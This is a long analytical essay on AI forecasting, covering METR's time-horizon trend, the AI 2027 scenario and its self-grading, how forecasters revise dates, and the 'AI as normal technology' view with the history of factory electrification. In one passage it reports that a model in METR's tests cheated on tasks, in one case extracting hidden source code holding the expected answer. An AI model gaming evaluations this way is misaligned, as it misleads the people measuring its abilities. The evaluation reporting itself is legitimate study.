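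A short window is better if something changed in 2024 and the change will last. One possible change is that developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long sequences of actions, rewarding them when the outcome was right. Kwa and colleagues thought this was more likely to raise the growth rate than to lower it, but also considered that it might be a one-time gain that ends when the easy improvements run out. As with any trend in Popper's sense, a forecaster needs to know whether the conditions behind it will persist, and the plot does not show this.

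In a note for METR (2026), Kwa reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the paper's publication. The paper's doubling time of 207 days implies growth of 2.5 times in nine months, and the 143 days it found for 2024 models implies 3.8 times. Both trends were too slow, but the trend for 2024 models came closer. Unlike the hindcasts of the population equation, this comparison tests the trends against results that nobody had when they were fitted. It covers only nine months, though, so it cannot show how long the faster growth will last.

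The trend also depends on which tasks are in the suite. When METR changed the suite, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The estimated task length fell by 35% and 57% for two early versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps for an AI system either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' horizons grew through much of this easier range in 2023 and 2024, so trends measured from that period may exaggerate the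 pace of progress. But horizons also grew from about one hour to more than five during 2025, above the easier range, so the acceleration was probably not just a product of the scale.

### A measure that ran out of tasks

To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which the system fails. None of the 228 tasks takes a person longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and people were timed on just five of those.

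In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The procedure had penalized steep curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallow curve crosses 50% further to the right, and removing the penalty cut their horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable choices on Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon was 11 hours and 59 minutes:

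- Without the publicly available tasks, the horizon is 7 hours and 11 minutes.
- With a rough correction for errors in the task lengths, it is 7 hours and 38 minutes.
- If METR pretends that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, it is 9 hours.

The last result is strange because better performance produces a shorter horizon. A logistic curve implies almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on them make the fitted curve shallower. Without very long tasks to constrain the other end, the 50% point, which defines the horizon, shifts toward longer tasks.

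Even the lowest of these figures is less than one doubling below the original estimate. Using it would delay the projected date when AI can do tasks that take a person a month of work by about two months at the fastest growth rate and five at the slowest. Errors of this size have little effect on a trend that runs from seconds to hours, but they make it hard to tell whether growth has sped up or slowed down in the last few months.

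By May METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Doublings to a working month |
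|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.9 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.2 |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – | Already past |

None of the three ways to handle cheating attempts is clearly right. Counting them as failures may underrate the model, since it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for exploiting flaws in the test. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed. METR did not consider any of the resulting figures robust, and judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

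METR published a new set of evaluations on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Longer tasks raise the limit on what the evaluations can measure, but timing people on them is expensive, and software can seldom grade a month's work.

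### Do the tasks resemble real work?

The trend could continue on METR's tasks without continuing in real jobs. METR based task lengths mostly on how long the work took outside contractors who were new to the projects. On four issues from METR's own software, contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI systems succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would suggest, but less often than the maintainers' times would. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to the work a newcomer does in a day than to what an experienced employee does.

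Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as unfamiliar situations, scarce resources and changing surroundings. Each extra feature lowered success by about 8 percentage points. But on tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. This suggests that AI systems do worse on messy tasks but are improving at a similar pace on both kinds. The evidence does not cover very messy work, because no task had more than eight of the features. The researchers thought that writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen.

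METR found that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen.

AI companies have recently published data on their own research. In September 2026 OpenAI reported how often its models succeeded on real tasks of different lengths for each month from January to July. Google released a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI extended its series in November. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates from these data that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

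METR had no reliable horizons for the newest models, so Naam compared these figures with horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Among models METR had measured, each gain of about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Much of this gap could come from the difference between contractors and experienced staff. If that difference explains a factor of 5 to 18, then messier tasks, differences in how the companies estimated task length, and errors in the inference from the index would have to explain the remaining factor of about two to eight. A constant gap would only delay the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take about 15 months at 89 days per doubling, or nearly three years at 207 days.

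Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply. This would be a more serious problem, since real work would then follow a different trend. However, his evidence covers four months at one company, and researchers may give a better model harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of its improvement. His evidence is still the most direct about real research, and it gives forecasters good reason not to apply METR's doubling time to that work without further proof.

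### From a horizon to a transformation

Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how easily someone can check the result, though critics often object to the 50% bar because few employers would keep someone who failed at half their tasks. Suppose a task takes a programmer eight hours, and an AI system succeeds half the time at negligible cost. If checking takes one hour, delegating takes an average of five hours of the programmer's time: one to check, plus half of eight to redo the failures. If checking takes five hours, delegating takes nine, and the programmer would do better to work alone.

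Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating. METR cannot measure horizons at 99%, which Kwa estimates would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. The 80% horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, so the required success rate has little effect on the growth rate but a large effect on when a system becomes useful for a particular job.

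Kwa and colleagues chose a working month as their milestone partly because new employees often start being productive after about that long. They also cited the researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that an AI could found companies and make scientific discoveries if it outperformed most knowledgeable people given a month for the same task. But Ngo was describing a general ability, and METR's trend covers mostly software. Its original tasks were also self-contained, whereas most months-long projects require people to work with others. Kwa points out that even a three-year horizon has no clear meaning, because it could describe a system that gets regular feedback from a manager or one that works entirely alone.

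In the November update, METR tested judgement more directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. A system could therefore have a very long horizon on tasks with a clear answer and still need people to decide which tasks are worth doing.

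Large productivity gains for individual workers can also lead to smaller gains in a company's results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes a METR investigation in which Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The first figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and the two cover different periods, but they show why a speedup on individual tasks shouldn't be taken as the speedup of a whole field, even though doubling the pace of AI research would still be a large effect.

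### What a trend without a known cause supports

From GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 14 times. Extending the line to a working month takes fewer than four more doublings, whereas the population equation required infinitely many. The regularity is a good reason to expect longer horizons on similar tasks next year, even if nobody can explain why the line is straight. But it doesn't indicate when the line will bend, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict whether or when growth will level off.

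They also give a reason to expect faster growth. A system that could do every task human experts can, however long it takes them, would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must become faster than exponential before anyone builds such a system. The argument depends on someone eventually building one, and it doesn't establish when the acceleration would begin. Kwa notes that in the AI Futures model, changing the assumption about how much easier or harder each doubling gets can move the date of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

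In its investigation of Anthropic, METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI systems that help with research, and rules out faster growth in training computation as the cause. If so, future growth depends on how much further AI can speed up research, and the average of past years may underestimate it. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because Anthropic had METR redact key evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate had not changed.

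The trend can serve as a working hypothesis because its versions soon lead to very different predictions. Over a year, the horizon grows 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days, 7-fold at 131 days, and between 3- and 4-fold at 207. One more year of data could separate the fastest from the slowest even if each measurement were wrong by a factor of two. But at the fastest rate, a 12-hour horizon would reach about 200 hours in a year, so METR would need many tasks that take people weeks. It would also need to fix a rule for scoring cheating before it sees the results. A planner who cares about jobs would need the same test on work that companies want done.

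## AI 2027, a dated scenario graded as it unfolds

METR's trend shows the length of tasks AI systems can do, but not what would happen once they could do most AI research work. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that runs to the end of 2027. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its research, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to catch up. OpenBrain automates all its coding in early 2027 and by the end of the year has *superintelligence*, AI that is much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

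### What the authors claimed for it

When Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard, announced the scenario, they wrote that they were highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare. Scott Alexander, another co-author, described it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, which implies about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least as quickly. Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, but he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year.

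The authors expected most of the scenario's details to be wrong. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave a chance of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goal that the story's AI systems develop. When the authors published later dates, some news reports treated this as a retreat from a prediction of AGI in 2027. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarizes their January 2026 reply that they had never been confident of that year. Their original documents support this, although the year in the title makes the misreading easy.

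Kokotajlo had used the same method before. His 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, went year by year from 2022 to 2026. The AI Futures Project says it held up well, and Alexander wrote that it could pass for a garbled but basically reasonable history of those years. One known miss is AI propaganda, which has been less effective than Kokotajlo feared. Both favourable verdicts come from his colleagues, who did not score his predictions against a baseline. People also noticed his scenario because it had turned out well, and few went back to read the others from 2021. The scenario is some evidence that he can foresee about four years of gradual progress. It is no evidence about AI taking over AI research, as happens in AI 2027, because it ended before that stage.

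### A simulation built from judgements

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside the story, uses a model to estimate when a company will have a *superhuman coder*. A company reaches this milestone when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

One version of the model extends METR's time horizon. Lifland started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. He guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, which is about 16 doublings away. He then gave weights to three possible shapes of growth:

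| Growth | Lifland's weight | Each doubling takes | Time to ten years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential | 10% | 10% longer than the last | 168 months | March 2039 |
| Exponential | 45% | As long as the last | 73 months | April 2031 |
| Faster than exponential | 45% | 10% less than the last | 37 months | April 2028 |

The dates in the table use only his central values. The full simulation also adjusts for cost, for models that companies have not yet released, and for AI speeding up research. It runs many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range. Some of these ranges are very wide, such as Lifland's 80% range for the required horizon, which runs from one month to 1,200 years.

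The version that Lifland trusted more begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had also tested people. It estimates when AI will match the best people on these tasks, then adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between the benchmark and real work, such as having to work in large codebases and without automatic feedback. Lifland's median estimates for the gaps add up to about 43 months of progress at the pace of 2024, compared with about 75 for those of professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

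To estimate the gap in feedback, Lifland multiplied several rough ranges together with the help of a language model, got 0.8 to 45 months, and kept the result because it seemed about right. The simulation therefore shows what the authors' judgements imply when combined, but adds no evidence for them. In December 2025, the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They also reported a bug that had overstated how much AI would speed up research along the way and had moved the median by about nine months.

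One author later recalled that they first set AGI in 2027 because it was his own median, which rested partly on a crude early version of the model rather than the published one. In the story the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but the forecasters' median dates for it, after allowing for factors outside the model, were 2028 (Jurkovic), 2030 (Lifland) and 2033 (FutureSearch). The year 2027 could still be one of the most likely, because the distributions have long tails of late dates that are each unlikely but together make the median later.

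### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined the model's code, which was only about 300 lines long. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), titotal objected most to the curve that grows faster than an exponential.

If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first one. With Lifland's numbers this is 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The population equation of 1960 reached infinity in the same way. With such a curve, the evidence about present-day AI has little influence on the forecast date. If the horizon in March 2025 had been one second instead of 15 minutes, reaching a horizon of ten years would be delayed by about 44 months on the exponential curve, but by only about five months on the faster one.

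Lifland and Jurkovic argued for an accelerating curve on the grounds that a person who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may require new skills. This makes some acceleration plausible but does not support a figure of 10% or a start in March 2025. Lifland answered that anyone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should also give less weight to the faster curve. In May 2025 he had already changed the model so that acceleration became more likely as horizons grew.

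The authors also conceded that a graph they had shared on social media did not show a typical run of their model. They dropped an argument for acceleration that relied on the difference between public and internal models. They agreed that their RE-Bench forecast did not fit well with their time horizon forecast, and that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out. They defended their guess at the highest possible RE-Bench score, arguing that the alternative was to fit no curve. titotal thought that most of the objections still applied to the May 2025 version.

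The two sides also disagreed about what to do with a weak model. titotal wanted strong conceptual reasons or a good fit to existing data before anyone based decisions on one. AI Futures Project, whose *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* discusses which kinds of futurism are useful, still considered its timelines model the least bad available. *The practical value of flawed models*, an essay written in reply to titotal, argues for acting on imperfect models, though its author had set the probability of the faster curve to about zero when trying out the code. A forum commenter pointed out that a formal model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson, who predicted that Soviet output would overtake American output.

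How much this matters depends on the decision. It matters little to someone who only needs to know whether AI could automate coding before 2032, because the exponential curve also implies that it could. It matters more for a plan that works only if this happens in 2027, because that date depends on the parts of the model that titotal criticized most convincingly.

### How to grade a story

Because AI 2027 contains many dated numbers, people can check it long before they know whether its ending is right. In February 2026 the authors published their own assessment, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Some of the results were:

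| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They gave each numerical prediction a *pace*, which is 1 if progress was as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 if it was half as fast. For example, AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench would rise 13 points from 72%, but it rose 2.5 points, about a fifth as much. The overall pace was about 0.65.

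The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging over all 15, the authors got a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred to average over categories, which gave 58–66%, because they consider computing power less informative than direct signs of what AI can do. That is a sensible reason, but readers told only that AI 2027 was "65% right" would not know that another reasonable method gave 84%.

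The grade also depends on which projection the authors compare with reality. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph that titotal had criticized.

The lowest grade, 17%, went to *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that uplift had risen about as steeply as expected, but from a lower starting level than AI 2027 had assumed. For example, if the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6 in a year and it actually rose from 1.05 to 1.35, both increases would be 0.3. But measured from the scenario's starting level, uplift would have risen by only 0.05, which is 17% of the predicted 0.3. The grade therefore combines slow progress with an overestimate of the starting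 level, though that overestimate still means reality is further behind the scenario.

The estimated pace of progress moved to about 75% of the scenario's in July 2026, and to 70–90% in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also changed which predictions were graded. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the large miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions for computing power. Some of the apparent speedup may therefore come from the new list. The largest error was now in the prediction of public attention to AI, as measured by one survey. A reader suggested leaving it out because AI does not improve faster when more people worry about it. Leaving it out would be reasonable for estimating when AI will arrive, but a grade of the whole scenario should include it.

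The pace also covers only the predictions expressed as numbers. The authors judged most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 correct, but admitted that some, such as the description of how companies train models to follow written rules, were already true when they published. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies' work into one national project in mid-2026, but this had apparently not happened by August.

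### Do the early chapters support the later ones?

The authors used this pace to adjust the scenario's later dates. The scenario has coding automated at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so coding would be automated around December 2027 and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. When the authors allowed for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, the dates became mid-2028 and mid-2030.

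This calculation assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their speed. But progress could run at 65% of the scenario's pace until 2028 and then level off, and the grades for 2025 would be the same. One reader of Second Thoughts described AI 2027 as two stories. In the first, things continue more or less as before until early 2027. In the second, AI goes quickly from doing well on benchmarks to doing most office work.

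Evidence supports one view over another only if it is more likely under that view. Suppose someone who expects an explosive takeoff had given revenue of at least $18 billion a 60% chance, and someone who expects AI to spread slowly had given it 50%. Reaching that revenue would then favour the explosive takeoff by only 1.2 to 1. Second Thoughts argued that the two views make similar predictions until AI is very advanced. Lifland objected that there will be evidence before then, though he worried that it would not be obvious enough to change people's minds.

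Other forecasters made similar errors about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, when the actual score was 81%. They also expected AI companies' combined revenue to be about half the actual figure. AI 2027 was closer on revenue, but its forecasts did not do enough better than theirs to confirm what is distinctive about the scenario.

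Uplift bears much more directly on the later chapters, because they depend on AI accelerating AI research. The scenario puts uplift at 1.9 by the end of 2026. Measurements so far vary widely. In a randomized trial by METR, open-source developers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. A later METR study found that AI made people 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which is probably an underestimate because those who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the estimated speedup in coding rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026. However, people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and research speeds up less than coding does because experiments also need computing power.

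METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is the best sign so far that the later chapters may be on track. It does not directly measure the speedup from AI that the scenario describes, since it includes anything else that made the models improve faster. The scenario also depends on AI's help with coding extending to the rest of research, where instructions are vague and results are hard to check. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026) lists this difference between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

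### Later, then earlier, then on a condition

The authors have revised their dates several times since publication. They also changed the milestone from the superhuman coder to the somewhat easier *automated coder*, an AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date | Revision | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lifland's models moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and from December 2028 to March 2030 | Mainly stronger diminishing returns in software research |
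| December 2025 | A new model put full automation of coding 3–5 years later than the old one | Largely a smaller speedup from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount | METR's horizons now seemed to double every 4 to 4.5 months |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates | Two new methods, and the new grading of AI 2027 |

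The AI Futures Project moved its dates later mostly because it rethought its model, as a critic of the model would have hoped. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) presents the December changes, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) presents those made in April. The project had told readers beforehand that it would revise its forecasts in both directions.

In August they added methods that extrapolate company revenue and coding uplift, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs. The uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the date is May 2028. If current uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the date becomes September 2027. If it is 1.04,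 which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the date is spring 2030. A reader objected that even a very large speedup for programmers doesn't show that AI can work without them. The authors replied that they expect AI to take over the work gradually, so uplift shows how close AI is to working without programmers.

Kokotajlo found it striking that the methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue all gave about the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift model before he set his inputs. The agreement would be stronger evidence if a separate team had produced each method. The authors also do not agree closely with one another. When a reader pointed out that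 the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had not narrowed, Lifland called the situation "somewhat concerning".

The August update also made the dates conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. Some of the authors had already assumed this while others had not, and their supplementary material had implied the opposite. With this condition, the dates are projections instead of forecasts. They are more useful to someone considering whether to slow AI down, because they describe what would happen otherwise. They are also harder to refute, since the authors could attribute a late arrival to a slowdown. To keep the claim testable, the authors would need to say in advance how much interference counts as a slowdown and how much delay it explains. On 24 November 2026, the AI Futures Project's blog listed no newer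 update of these timelines.

### When a changed date is not a mistake

Critics often take a moving date as proof that a forecaster does not know what they are doing. Whether it is depends on what happens to the probability of arrival by a fixed deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and expects next year's evidence to move her either to 30% or to 10%. She must consider the rise three times as likely as the fall, because 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25%. If she expected to be higher on average, she should raise her estimate now. A rational forecaster's probability for a fixed date therefore has no predictable drift:

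probability today = expected probability later

A median date can drift predictably without any mistake. Take a forecaster who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year in which it has not yet arrived. The chance that it is still missing after n years is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to one half after 6.6 years. As long as AGI does not arrive, her median is always 6.6 years away:

| If AGI has not arrived by the start of | Her median | Her probability for the end of 2030 |
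|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Mid-2032 | 41% |
| 2027 | Mid-2033 | 34% |
| 2028 | Mid-2034 | 27% |
| 2029 | Mid-2035 | 19% |

Her probability for 2030 also falls in the table, but only because the table leaves out the cases in which AGI arrives. At the start of 2026, she sees a 10% chance that AGI will arrive within the year, which would put her at 100%, and a 90% chance that it won't, which would put her at 34%. These average to 41%. Similarly, a forecaster who gave AI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year could repeat the old joke that it is always twenty years away and be perfectly consistent, because her median arrival date would always be twenty years off.

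This excuses only people who held such a view from the start. Someone who expects AI to approach a threshold steadily should think arrival more likely each year than the year before, so her median date should slip by less than a year for every year that passes. If it slips by more, either she has learned something that counts against her earlier view or that view was too confident.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. By the end of the year, he expected even the automated coder only in late 2029. The eight or nine months that had passed cannot explain that delay, so he had changed his mind. A few months later he moved his forecast earlier again, to mid-2028. If he had only been postponing a failed prediction, every revision would have been to a later date.

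A forecaster who changes her estimate often can also change it by too much. If she is rational and starts at probability p, her squared changes add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the question has an answer. For a starting estimate of 25%, that is about 0.19. Five swings of 20 percentage points exceed this, because they add up to 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. She can exceed the average on one question by chance, but if she does so on many questions, she is reacting too strongly to news.

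Both tests need more than medians. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August update, Kokotajlo's probability of AI that matches top experts at nearly every intellectual task by the end of 2027 had gone from 25% to 23%. If the 25% dates from April and he had spread it evenly over the remaining months, four and a half months without such an AI would have lowered it to about 20%. If he had placed nearly all of it in late 2027, it should have stayed near 25%. The change to 23% is therefore compatible with his having learned very little between the two forecasts.

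### The moving dates on Metaculus

The same reasoning applies to Metaculus, whose community median for the first general AI system had fallen to 2033 by 2023 and was about 2031 at the start of 2025. Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) gives a figure for February 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions gives one for July, and a commenter on the AI Futures Project's August update quoted one for September.

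| Date of the forecast | Median | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning of 2025 | About 2031 | About 6 |
| February 2026 | July 2033 | 7.4 |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 |
| 4 September 2026 | February 2033 | 6.4 |

In little more than a year, spanning 2025, the median forecast for AGI moved about two years later. If forecasters had assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI, the passing of time without it would explain only about half of that shift, so they seem to have become more doubtful, as Kokotajlo did. Between February and July 2026 they moved the median nine months earlier, although another five months had passed without AGI. Within six weeks, it had moved back by nearly half that amount. This quick reversal may only reflect a change in who was forecasting, since anyone can join or leave and old predictions can go out of date.

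Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, which has to pass fewer tests. Its median was February 2028 in February 2026 and late August 2028 in late July, so it slipped by about six months in under six. A constant chance of arrival of about 30% a year would produce roughly this slip, because it keeps the median two years away. The slip alone therefore doesn't show that the forecasters kept being wrong. To tell whether they had learned anything, one would have to compare the probabilities they gave in February and July for a single deadline, such as the end of 2028.

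## AI as normal technology, a forecast from slow diffusion

The forecasts on Metaculus, like those in AI 2027, mostly concern what AI systems will be able to do. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that nobody could infer when society will change from the date AI gains a capability, because people and organisations are slow to make use of a new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, published the essay in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027. They present it as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it.

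"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. The paper argues that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines took over most physical work after the industrial revolution. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes its expectation that people's jobs will increasingly consist of working with AI and controlling it. The paper therefore fits poorly among the sceptics in Fisher and Severini's scheme. AI could take fifty years to do all this and still be transformative, as the industrial revolution was over decades. The paper disagrees with AI 2027 mainly about speed and about whether people could lose control of AI.

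### Four stages, each with its own speed

*Lab vs. Life*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, explains the four stages through which Narayanan and Kapoor expect each advance to pass. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, gives examples of the first three:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model.
2. Companies build products with it, such as an AI code editor.
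3. People choose to use the products, for instance to make simple apps.
4. Organisations, laws and habits change to suit the new way of working.

Later stages also affect earlier ones. A company can learn about some of a product's failures only from its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that anyone could develop superintelligence in relative isolation, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027.

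Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last two stages, adoption and reorganisation, to take decades, so they worry less than other forecasters about the date of AGI. Suppose invention and product development take 10 more years, and adoption and reorganisation another 30. If the first two stages went twice as fast, the whole process would take 35 years instead of 40. If the last two did, it would take 25. The conclusion depends on adoption and reorganisation being slow, and the evidence for that comes mostly from earlier technologies.

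### Why factories had to be rebuilt

The usual example is the electric motor. Thomas Edison had a working light bulb in 1879 and generating stations in New York and London by 1881. The economic historian Paul David (1990) reports that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors made up less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took roughly another two decades to reach half.

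In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. History News Network describes how owners stacked several floors around the engine and placed certain machines close to it, even where this made no sense for the flow of work. When they first switched to electricity, they replaced only the engine, so productivity barely improved. According to BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, many owners considered electric drive but still chose steam until about 1910.

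The larger gain came from using many small motors. Small steam engines wasted too much energy to be practical, but small electric motors worked well. An owner could give each group of machines its own motor, run it only when needed, and arrange the machines in the order of the work. This often required a new building and new skills, so an owner whose steam plant still worked had good reason to wait.

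Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* compares individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Some firms can therefore benefit from a technology well before it transforms the economy, and national statistics may not show these early gains.

### Is electricity the right comparison?

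David (1989) compared computers to dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s. He wrote that people in 1900 might have said dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". He also warned that the comparison would have many limitations if taken very literally.

The economist Paul Krugman says that studying electrification helped economists understand and predict the delayed payoff from information technology. That payoff came in the 1990s but faded disappointingly early. Krugman would give equal weight to this episode and to the boom after the Second World War, when productivity grew quickly without radical new technologies. A forecaster who uses only electricity as the reference class would expect AI to start slowly and then have a large, lasting effect. The history of computers also supports expecting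 a slow start, but it makes the large, lasting effect less certain.

It is also unclear which event marks the start of AI's diffusion. Electric motors reached half of factory power about forty years after Edison's light bulb. If ChatGPT, released in 2022, corresponds to the bulb, AI should reach the same point around 2062. But Narayanan and Kapoor apply their view to every technology that people call AI. Businesses began to use expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, around 1980, and counting from then would put the halfway point around 2020. Kurzweil and Modis had the same problem with their milestones, since the dates depend on which events the forecaster chooses to match.

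Electricity is therefore a good comparison if companies must reorganise before AI helps them much, and if only people can do the reorganising. The first condition holds in many workplaces today, but the second may not hold for much longer.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

A sufficiently capable AI system could help a company reorganise around it, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. It could redesign procedures, write the software that connects old databases, and train staff. If it could learn a job as a new employee does, the company might not have to reorganise at all. Entrepreneurs could also start new companies around AI and take customers from those that adapt too slowly.

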